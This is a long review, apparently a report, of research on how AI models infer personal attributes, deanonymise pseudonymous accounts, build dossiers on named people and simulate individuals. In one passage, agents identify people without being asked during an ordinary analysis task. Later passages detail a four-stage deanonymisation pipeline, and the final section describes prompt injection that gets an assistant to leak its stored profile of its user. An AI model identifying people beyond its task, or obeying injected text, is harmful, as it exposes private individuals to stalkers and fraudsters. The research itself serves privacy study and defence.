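Many tests make inference look easier than it is because their designers plant the clues. In *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a program selects which facts about an invented user will leak, then spreads clues to them across ten posts. The average user leaks more than 15 facts. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which found that six models beat human judges at inferring 12 attributes from text and images, also used invented profiles. Journalists at The Straits Times invented a man called Marcus and, already knowing his attributes, wrote questions he might ask a chatbot. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly inferred many of those attributes.

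Models are less accurate for some attributes. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested four models on inferring Twitter users' interests and occupations. The best model got 78.3% of broad occupational groups right but only 61.9% of the more specific ones, and the weakest got 2.6% of those.

People rate their own profiles more favourably. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 participants rated 252 inferences about themselves from 0 to 5 and gave all but 13 a 4 or 5. The system's confidence was on average 0.68 points lower than the participants' ratings. The group was small, and people may be generous when rating a plausible description of themselves. Two participants gave 11 of the 13 low ratings, so the system may work well for most people and badly for a few.

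Other experiments found that models were far too confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by three writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about ice hockey tickets. When the models had to match the answers to the writers, three did about as well as random guessing but reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, while Claude Fable 5 matched all three answers correctly in 33 of 36 sessions. But when the models had to estimate the ages without a list to choose from, even Fable 5 came within three years of the teenager's age, or gave a range that included it, only 26% of the time.

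Lee chose the three texts because they contradict the stereotypes, so the experiment can't show how often such mistakes happen. It does show that a confidence score may not measure accuracy, since for five of the six models, higher confidence did not go with more correct answers. AutoProfiler's scores had seemed reliable because its checkers judged whether the posts supported a claim, whereas Lee could check answers against the writers' real ages.

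Models also fill gaps with stereotypes or invented details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for things like a birthday gift idea or a description of the person's flat. A separate model then checked each personal claim against the three facts. On average, 10.5% of the claims rested on stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis. Together, these made up 35% to 49% of claims depending on the model, and 27% to 59% depending on the task. Some tasks invited invention, since three facts aren't enough to describe someone's flat.

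Profiles of people who fitted common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who does yoga, contained more unsupported claims (44.8%) than profiles of people who defied them, such as a male nursery teacher who lifts weights (37.0%). An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures don't measure how often the profiles were wrong. But if an attacker or advertiser stores such claims alongside facts the person stated, readers of the profile can't tell them apart.

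A model may guess a person's demographics even when it has no evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models for this, using questions that contained no information about the user's demographics. Instructing the models to abstain when they lacked evidence substantially reduced the guesses. A developer who wants a cautious assistant can include that instruction, but someone building profiles of strangers has no reason to.

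## Can AI identify an anonymous account or compile a dossier on a named person?

A model that infers a forum user's job, age and region hasn't identified them, because thousands of people may fit that description. To name the user, an attacker must match the description to a named record, such as a LinkedIn page, a staff list or a newspaper interview. An attacker can also start with a name and look for that person's pseudonymous accounts or compile public information about them into a dossier.

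Researchers showed long before language models that a few facts can be enough to identify someone. Around 2000, Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code (the US postcode), date of birth and sex together single out about 87% of Americans. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so in an area with 10,000 residents spread evenly across them, about 84% would share theirs with nobody. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to named reviews on the film website IMDb. They gave more weight to rarely rated films, because two people are less likely to share those by chance. Both methods needed structured data, meaning tables with the same kinds of entry on each side. Forum posts aren't structured this way, so someone had to read them, and few people were worth that effort.

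In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. They took 1,000 users' ratings, copied a few from one user, blurred the stars and dates, and asked the agents to find that user's record. With eight ratings, Narayanan and Shmatikov's original algorithm found the right user at least 98% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. With two, it succeeded 56.0% to 60.2% of the time, depending on its settings, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5 and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. The algorithm was designed for this task, whereas the agents had only general instructions in plain English.

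### Agents that search the web

Researchers who tested deanonymisation on real pseudonymous accounts would expose people and couldn't check their answers. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, therefore started with people whose identities were known. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed their name, usernames, personal web addresses and the names of projects that would directly identify the user. It kept employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues.

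An agent with web search then received each summary and either named a person or abstained. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The same agent did worse on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics whose usernames had given away their real names, and named the wrong person for five. It identified nine of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages on a careers forum, and got one wrong. Many people on the careers forum discussed software jobs in general terms, and little distinguished them without their direct identifiers.

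Ko and colleagues tested a harder kind of record, the search histories that AOL released in 2006 with users' names removed. They discarded histories in which users had searched for themselves, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose promising histories, this result can't be generalized to all AOL users. Identifying a user also links that person to their old searches, which may concern an illness, a lawsuit or a family crisis.

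Agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues built small test cases that each paired an anonymised source with another source about named people, then gave agents an ordinary analysis task involving both. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers explicitly asked for the identity, GPT-5 found it in 19 of 20. An analyst who never meant to identify anyone could therefore receive a report that names someone.

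### What each of the four stages adds

A web-searching agent gives one answer per person, and it is hard to tell how much the search engine contributed. Lermen and colleagues also built a pipeline with separate extract, search, reason and calibrate stages. They tested it as a stalker might use it, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

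In the extract stage, a language model turns a user's posts into a short biography. For the beekeeper on the gardening forum, it might record her hobby, her two sons and a probable job in a hospital. The biography replaces the table that the older attacks needed.

The search stage computes an embedding for each biography and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. It takes little enough compute to run on every account, and it can match "ward rounds" with "hospital nurse" although they share no words. But many people have similar lives, and the right account often isn't the closest one.

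In the reason stage, a language model therefore reads the 100 closest candidates and picks one or none. If it picks one, a stronger model compares that candidate with the target in detail. It might find that one account mentions two sons and the other two daughters, a difference that would barely change the embedding. Reading all 89,000 biographies this way for each target would cost too much, so the search has to narrow them down first.

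In the calibrate stage, the pipeline gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only matches that score above a threshold. The attacker can raise the threshold to get higher precision at lower recall.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. An attribute that c people share has the weight

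w = 1 / log(1 + c)

An attribute shared by ten people counts almost four times as much as one shared by 10,000. The similarity of two people is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of the attributes either has. The table shows the proportion of targets each method found at two levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
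|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the rise from 0.1% to 45.1% comes from having a model read the shortlist and judge its own certainty. The closest embedding is a fair guess, but it doesn't reliably show whether the guess is right, so a strict precision requirement eliminates nearly all the matches found by search alone. The extra reasoning made a difference at 99% precision but not at 90%. The contribution of extraction is less clear, because the Netflix-style method also used a language model to extract attributes from the Hacker News posts.

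Another experiment separates the last two stages. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, leaving out a year in the middle, and tried to match each earlier half to its later half among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, extract and search alone found 16.0% of the matches. Having a model choose from the 15 closest candidates raised this to 20.3%. The researchers then ran a tournament in which a smaller model repeatedly chose the more plausible of two proposed matches, and used the final ranking as the confidence score. This raised recall to 38.4%, compared with 0.2% for a Netflix-style comparison of the forums each user posted in. A tournament needs many targets to compare, so it suits someone working through a whole site better than someone trying to identify one person.

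A longer list of candidates makes the task only moderately harder. With 1,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the pipeline found 68.3% of targets at 90% precision, and with 89,000 it found 55.2%. Extending the trend to a million accounts gives about 45%, though nobody has run the test at that size.

### When most accounts have no match

These tests included only people who could be found. The Hacker News users had once published the link that the researchers removed, which suggests that they weren't trying to hide, and they may have written more freely about themselves than someone with a real secret would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably makes their recall figures too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about them.

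Even if that is so, precision will fall when fewer of the accounts have a match. Suppose an attacker runs the pipeline on 1,000 accounts that all have a match, and it gets 450 right and 5 wrong. Its precision is 450 out of 455, or 99%. Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 accounts have a match. The pipeline finds 45 of them and, if it still makes about 5 mistakes per 1,000 accounts, its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%. If only ten accounts have a match, it finds four or five and makes about five mistakes, so about half of the people it names don't own the account.

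Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula:

precision = πr / (πr + πm + (1 − π)n)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and r is the recall. Of the accounts with a match, m is the share for which the attacker names the wrong person, and n is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker names anyone. The example uses r = 0.45 and m = n = 0.005. In practice n could well be larger than m, because when an account has no match, the true owner isn't on the list to outrank similar candidates.

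An attacker can compensate by raising the threshold. The researchers calculated that the pipeline without the tournament would still find at least 9% of the findable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This figure is uncertain because it requires the pipeline to wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the test included only about 5,000 such accounts. The pipeline made no mistakes at that threshold, but the test was too small to tell a rate of one in a million from one in 10,000. A single mistake would have meant a rate of one in 5,000, which would reduce precision to about 4%.

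### Real transcripts and invented ones

The closest thing to a test on people who had been promised some privacy used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI system had interviewed 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. Tianshi Li, a researcher at Northeastern University, tried to identify 24 of the scientists by matching their descriptions of projects to published papers, and identified six. Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those identifications correct. In the other two, the transcript contradicted the published career of the person named.

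The nine matches are 27% of the 33 scientists but 7% of all 125. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgment, because nobody outside Anthropic can look up who the interviewees were. A named scientist may fit every detail of a transcript even though the interviewee was someone else in the same laboratory.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. They then built interviews with known subjects so that they could score the answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves by name in a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, collected facts from the pages those people had linked to, and had a model write interviews in the style of Anthropic's. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges couldn't tell the invented interviews from real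 ones.

The five best of 15 model set-ups each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company monitoring them. These figures are weak evidence about the general public, since everyone in the set had chosen to be known online. The gap between 48% and 3.4% is probably due more to differences between the people than to the method, although Wen and Li used a weaker model on the real interviews.

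In the experiment, finding the right person was harder for the models than recognising them. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models named them 91.2% of the time, but even the best set-up's searches returned the right person for only 53.3% of interviews. A person is therefore safe from identification mainly when no search leads to them.

Models can also identify people without searching the web. With web access turned off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training. Lermen and colleagues could not rule out that memorised posts had inflated their own results, though memory alone wouldn't explain why more reasoning helped. According to Wen and Li, memory accounts for about half of the successes for some models. Turning off an assistant's web search would not protect people who are well documented in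 its training data.

The models' confidence scores would also help an attacker judge which names were correct. In the six best set-ups, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models marked as high-confidence. Other models' confidence scores were much less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44% of the time when it reported "high" confidence and 97% when it reported "very high". When the right person was in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific, unconnected person in 81.6% of cases.

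### Dossiers on named people

Starting from a name is easier because the name itself is a search term. For *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 computer scientists who agreed to be investigated. They gave their program only each person's name and employer. The program uses a language model to write search queries, discard results that look irrelevant or repeat known facts, read the remaining pages and check that they concern the right person. The model then adds, corrects or deletes entries in the profile and uses the gaps to decide what to search for next. The program also examines photographs for readable text and signs of location.

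With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program collected an average of 96 facts about each person in about 21 minutes, and 93% were correct, which leaves about seven false facts per dossier. With GPT-4o, it collected 70 facts in about five minutes, and 92% were correct, but the model refused to investigate 30% of the people. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes, with no errors. The researchers estimated the program's cost at under $3 per person.

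Academics are close to the worst case for privacy, as Chen and colleagues point out, because their publications, employers and professional pages are all public and well organised. The program would have far less to work with if someone's name appeared only in a parish newsletter. The comparison with humans also favours the program, since 18 minutes is a short investigation.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes dossiers using only sources that anyone can query online. When asked intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, the agent matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

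Volunteers also read dossiers about themselves and rated them as highly accurate. Their median estimate of how long a person would have taken to do the work was 30 hours. They were well placed to judge accuracy, at least for matters such as where they live and whom they are related to. The time estimate is less reliable, because most people have never investigated anyone and may overestimate how long it takes.

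The agent occasionally found evidence of affairs, relatives whom the volunteers had not made public, and home addresses. Some of this came from methods beyond an ordinary web search. For example, the agent worked out a programmer's time zone from the records attached to their code and found parts of websites by guessing their URLs. Someone whose social media accounts are all private could still leave such clues without knowing it.

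Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how they felt about such searches. The participants rated conclusions drawn from many sources as more invasive than single facts, but disagreed widely about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all. Much of the discomfort seems to come from combining information that was harmless where it first appeared, such as a school's prize list, a running club's results and a photograph of a front garden.

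### Was it cost that protected people?

Paleka and colleagues argue that cost has always protected privacy online, because investigating the average person was never worth the money. Lermen and colleagues make the same argument about pseudonyms. Their models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but following up those clues is now cheap.

The argument is mostly right. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $20 from knowing who is behind an account. Paying an investigator $150 for three hours' work would lose money, but using an agent that costs $1.50 to $6 per correct name would be profitable. The fraudster could then work through a whole forum without choosing a victim in advance.

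The estimate of $1.50 to $6 per correct name comes from accounts that all had a findable owner. If only one in ten had one, and each attempt cost the same, a correct name would cost $15 to $60, and most of the fraudster's profit would be gone. The attacker would then do better to screen accounts first and pursue only those with plenty of clues, so talkative users lose their protection well before quiet ones.

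Skill mattered too, although this was partly a matter of money, since people without it could hire someone who had it. Ko and colleagues count expertise and purpose-built algorithms among the old barriers, and their Netflix experiment suggests that both have fallen along with the price. An abusive former partner who could never have designed a matching algorithm, and would have been embarrassed to hire a detective, can now type a request. Some models would refuse it, but in Chen's tests most didn't once they had web search.

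Sceptics reply that careful use of a pseudonym still protects people, and the experiments offer them some support. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and several specialist ones, then tried to match the two halves using only the films each user had discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places. Only a quarter of the career posters and 3.4% of Anthropic's interviewees were identified. The people in these groups hadn't necessarily been careful, but most stayed anonymous because they had revealed little.

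With ten or more films in common, however, the figure was 48.1%. Someone mentioning a tenth film is unlikely to think it will identify them, so staying anonymous means being careful for as long as the account is in use. Opening a new account doesn't necessarily help, as the experiment with the halved Reddit histories shows. Those users had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap and weren't trying to disguise themselves, so a person who changed the subjects they discussed as well as their username would be harder to follow.

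Removing names from a text often does not prevent AI from identifying its subject. Wen and Li ran standard name-masking software on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Afterwards, at least one model could still identify the subjects of 85.3% of them, because a job, a project and a span of years can together point to one person.

No experiment has measured how well very careful pseudonymous users stay anonymous, because researchers can check an identification only when the person has revealed who they are. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen suggests that users ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from their posts and, if so, assume that an AI agent probably could too.

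An account that AI can't identify today may become identifiable later, because its old posts can stay online as models improve. On the 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, named 42.0% of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95.1%. The comparison favors the newer model because it was allowed to reason at length, which the older one can't do.

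## How well can a model predict what one particular person will say or do?

A dossier describes what a person has already said and done. The last layer of a profile, the predictive model, estimates how they would answer a new question or what they will do next. This differs from attribute inference, which guesses an existing fact such as a writer's age, because the answer may not exist yet and the person may not know it themselves.

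Researchers use three main methods to predict what a person will say or do. They compress the record of the person's life into an embedding, fine-tune a language model on the choices of thousands of people, or build a digital twin from one person's data.

### A life as a sequence of events

Denmark keeps detailed registers of its roughly 6 million residents. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, turned the records from 2008 to 2015 into one sequence of events per person and trained a network called life2vec on these sequences. An event might be a salary payment, a hospital diagnosis or a move to another town. The researchers wrote each event as a short sentence in an artificial language, whose words stand for things like a type of job, a disease or one of 100 income levels. They added the date and the person's age to each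 sentence and put the sentences in chronological order.

In the first stage, the researchers trained the network to fill in hidden words and to recognise whether events were in the right order. They didn't specify that the income levels formed a scale, but the network's embeddings for them ended up in order from lowest to highest. In the second stage, the network learned to predict one outcome and compressed each life into a single embedding for that purpose. The same person therefore gets one list of numbers for predicting death and another for predicting personality.

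The researchers tested whether life2vec could predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after the records ended. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the other methods, which included actuarial life tables. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reports an accuracy of more than 78%, but notes that few people of this age die, so guessing that everyone survives would also be accurate.

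As with the predictions from Facebook Likes, most people flagged for something rare are false alarms. If a model correctly identifies 78% of the people who will die and 78% of those who won't, and 10 people in 1,000 die within four years, fewer than 4 in 100 of the people it flags will die. In Northeastern University's article *A new AI model can predict human lifespan, researchers say*, Lehmann, one of the life2vec researchers, said that many of the people at the highest predicted risk did die. Deaths among people at low predicted risk had causes the model couldn't foresee, such as car accidents.

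The team also used life2vec to predict people's answers to four personality questions, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better than a simpler network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. The simpler network also picked up some signs of personality, so a large part of life2vec's success comes from the data.

*LifeSentence* (2026) needs data from far fewer people because it starts from an existing language model. It fine-tunes that model on the records of about 65,000 people, with each event described in ordinary language. It outperformed traditional statistical models across 18 prediction tasks.

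Some outcomes remain hard to predict even with more data. In an earlier project, 160 research teams used more than 15 years of data on one group of children to predict how their lives would turn out, and their predictions were mostly inaccurate. Savcisens and colleagues argue that more detailed records allow better predictions. But *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) found that even with records of a whole population, researchers could not predict well who would have a child. One of the models in that study worked much like life2vec and was trained on about 19 million life sequences.

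### A language model trained on people's choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They described each experiment in words, including what each participant saw and chose. During training, they corrected only the model's predictions of the participants' choices, so it didn't learn to predict the instructions.

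The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and measured how well the model, called Centaur, predicted their choices. The error on each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur's average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. An average error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, for the person's real choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

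Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. For example, the training data included gambling games with two options but not a particular game with three. Centaur's error on that game was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the psychologists' model.

Centaur predicts a person's choices from their earlier choices in the same experiment and from what it has learned about people in general. It has no other information about the person. When it predicts someone's twentieth choice, it has the previous nineteen, so it can learn that this person rarely takes risks. When the researchers had Centaur play a game using its own earlier choices, it produced the same mixture of strategies as a human population, with some simulated players planning ahead and others repeating whatever had worked. It can therefore simulate a varied group of plausible people, but this doesn't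 help it predict a particular person it has never observed.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that Centaur's success shows it works like a human mind. That matters more to psychologists than to an attacker, who needs only correct predictions. In later work, summarised in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), Binz and colleagues found a more practical limit. Giving an ordinary chat model a persona to play did not improve its predictions of individuals in psychology experiments. The training that turns a language model into a chatbot also made it behave less like people.

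### Digital twins and the 85% figure

To make a digital twin of a person, software adds the person's data to a model's input, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The model doesn't need to be trained on the person.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers built a twin of each person from the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart.

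The first version of the study reported that the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. This is often quoted as if the twins were right 85% of the time. In fact it is a ratio, called normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / people's agreement with their own earlier answers

The division allows for people changing their minds, misreading questions or not much caring which answer they give. In the revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 87%. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised the twins' accuracy to 72.8%, or 92% after normalisation.

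Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building such twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and reactions to classic psychology experiments. They withheld the answers about the experiments and a set of shopping choices from the twins, then tested whether the twins could predict them. The participants answered these questions again at least two weeks later.

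The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which Toubia and colleagues give as about 87.7% of the human level. Dividing 71.7 by 0.877 gives 81.8, so people agreed with their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. (The score gives partial credit. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one step out of six and scored 83%.)

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a man is undecided about whether most people can be trusted and says yes on 80% of days. He gives the same answer on two occasions 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 80% divided by 68%, or 118%.

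The twins reproduced 8 of the 15 experimental effects that the people had shown. In one question, a flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine against it kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Another experiment shows people a high or low number before asking how many African countries are in the United Nations, which normally pulls their guesses towards that number. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Language models know many things that the people they imitate don't, and they struggle to answer without using that knowledge.

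### When the most common answer is enough

Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question. A program that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. If people agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time, the program's normalised accuracy is 70/82, or 85%.

The General Social Survey has the same problem. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, always picking the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% after normalisation. Twins that had only demographic data, such as age, sex, race and party, scored 60.4%. A better way to judge a twin is to ask how far it gets from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency:

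(twin's accuracy − accuracy of the most common answer) / (people's own agreement − accuracy of the most common answer)

For the interview twins this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%. It is 67% for the twins that also had survey answers, and 5% for the demographic twins. The twins built from more data therefore capture something about the individual, though less than the 85% and 92% figures suggest.

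Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. The demographic twins matched this simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

Another test is whether the twins capture differences between people. For a single question, researchers use a correlation to check whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. If every twin gives the same answer, the correlation is zero, even if that answer is accurate on average. The correlation must be calculated across people, because across one person's answers to many questions, a twin can score well just by reproducing preferences that almost everyone shares, such as liking holidays more than queues. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital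 Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the original interview study calculated the correlation across questions.

### Three tests on new questions

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They compared 1,784 people on 164 outcomes with their twins, which were models given each person's answers to the earlier 500 questions. The twins scored 74.8%. Models given 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a model given no personal data scored 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%.

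The full twins captured differences between people better than the demographic ones did, but their average correlation was only 0.20. Their answers therefore account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people on a typical question.

Kinzinger and Hartmann had better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. For each of 500 people, they gave open-weight models up to 766 answers and tested them on 183 other answers. The best combination of model and method was 78.8% accurate, and another combination had a correlation of 0.59. The table shows one model, Qwen 3, whose results without personal data are available for comparison.

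| Test | No personal data | Demographics only | Full personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, accuracy | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| 19 new studies, accuracy | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 19 new studies, correlation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| German panel, accuracy | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| German panel, correlation | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The accuracies in different rows aren't comparable, because the General Social Survey test counts only exact matches, while the others give partial credit. The gain within each row is more informative. It is large for the two general surveys and almost zero for the 19 new studies.

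Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel contains more information that distinguishes people from one another. The choice of questions probably matters too. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the personal data, so the model could usually see answers closely related to a question about someone's job or housing. In the General Social Survey test, Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. The new studies asked about situations that the earlier 500 questions had barely covered.

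In the German data, adding personal information beyond demographics raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the third of questions that were hardest to predict without personal data, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. The hard questions were largely those on which a person's answer differed from the usual one.

### People far from the average

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had them complete a 60-question personality test as each user. Posts are closer to what a stranger could collect. The models were GPT-4 and three small open-weight ones, all well behind the current best.

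On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.58 when it saw no posts and 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. The posts therefore seem to have helped only a little. Most of the users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that guesses "quite open" for everyone does well. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

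Across most traits and models, predictions usually stayed near the population average or near the answers the model gave without seeing any posts. They were least reliable for people with unusually high or low scores, and giving the models more text didn't consistently help. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the Twin-2K-500 tests on newer models and got accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as the original result. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The best model reproduced 11 of 16 experimental effects and the weakest reproduced 5.

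Digital twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment without providing any information about the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average unchanged, but no twin would correspond to its person. The researchers reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that the twins often captured the average effect but provided little information about who differed from it. Newer models and more personal data improved some results, but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a study would need.

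### What an adversary could use

Predictions about groups are the easiest to make because they need no personal data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop and estimates how groups of Europeans would answer a survey. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. On questions left out of its training, about 4.5 in every 100 predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real results. This is a small improvement on using the national figure for every group, which gives about 5.6.

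A fraudster or propagandist could use such a model to compare versions of a message before sending any, but only as a rough guide. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the average answer from the twins missed the human average by about as much as a survey of ten people would. In the five experiments tested by Park and colleagues, the best twins ranked the effects in nearly the right order but typically made them almost five times too large. An attacker might therefore pick the right message but greatly overestimate how many people would fall for it. Group predictions also don't identify which recipients would.

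Predictions of a person's opinions and personality can be specific to that person if the attacker has the right material. Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, and accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The Facebook users in the personality study had written 867 words on average, which helped much less. The models in that study were older, but the content also differed, since the interviews covered childhood, family, work and politics, while status updates may cover none of these. Someone with a few pages of a target's frank conversation could guess reasonably well at views the target has never stated, which would help in choosing how to approach them.

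People's choices are harder to predict when something is at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of twins built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people made the same choices again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose whatever earned the most money, just as they had chosen the lower-risk vaccine. An attacker who wanted to know whether a particular person would pay a ransom would learn little from a twin.

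Habits are different because a model can predict them from the person's own past behaviour. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) notes that people keep returning to a small set of websites, and that complicated models don't always predict their next visit better than simple ones. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's next action from screenshots and other records of a month's phone use. Its dataset covers 20 people and more than 360,000 actions. An attacker would need spyware or access to a similar log, but could then learn when someone usually checks their bank account or is likely to be asleep.

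A prediction about a life event can also be profitable even if it is usually wrong about the individual. An insurer that charged more to everyone a model flagged as likely to die would overcharge most of them, but could still gain if the flagged group had more deaths than average. Savcisens and colleagues forbid using life2vec for profiling or automated decisions about individuals, and Danish law restricts access to the data. Lehmann told Scientific American that equally invasive tools probably exist already, and that he would not feel comfortable building one in the United States, which has no federal data privacy law.

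## What can an attacker learn from an AI system that already holds a profile of its user?

A person's AI assistant may already hold a better profile of them than an attacker could build by finding their posts, drawing inferences and guessing the rest. The assistant's notes may cover the person's job, family, illnesses and plans. An attacker can get access to these notes by placing a prompt injection in a web page or email that the assistant reads.

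### How assistants remember

Assistants store information about a user in several forms, and many combine them. Some add a short summary of the user to every conversation. Some keep a history of old conversations, which the model searches when a request seems to need it. Others turn each note about the user into an embedding and retrieve the notes whose embeddings are closest to the user's latest message, so a question about restaurants can bring up the note "allergic to shellfish".

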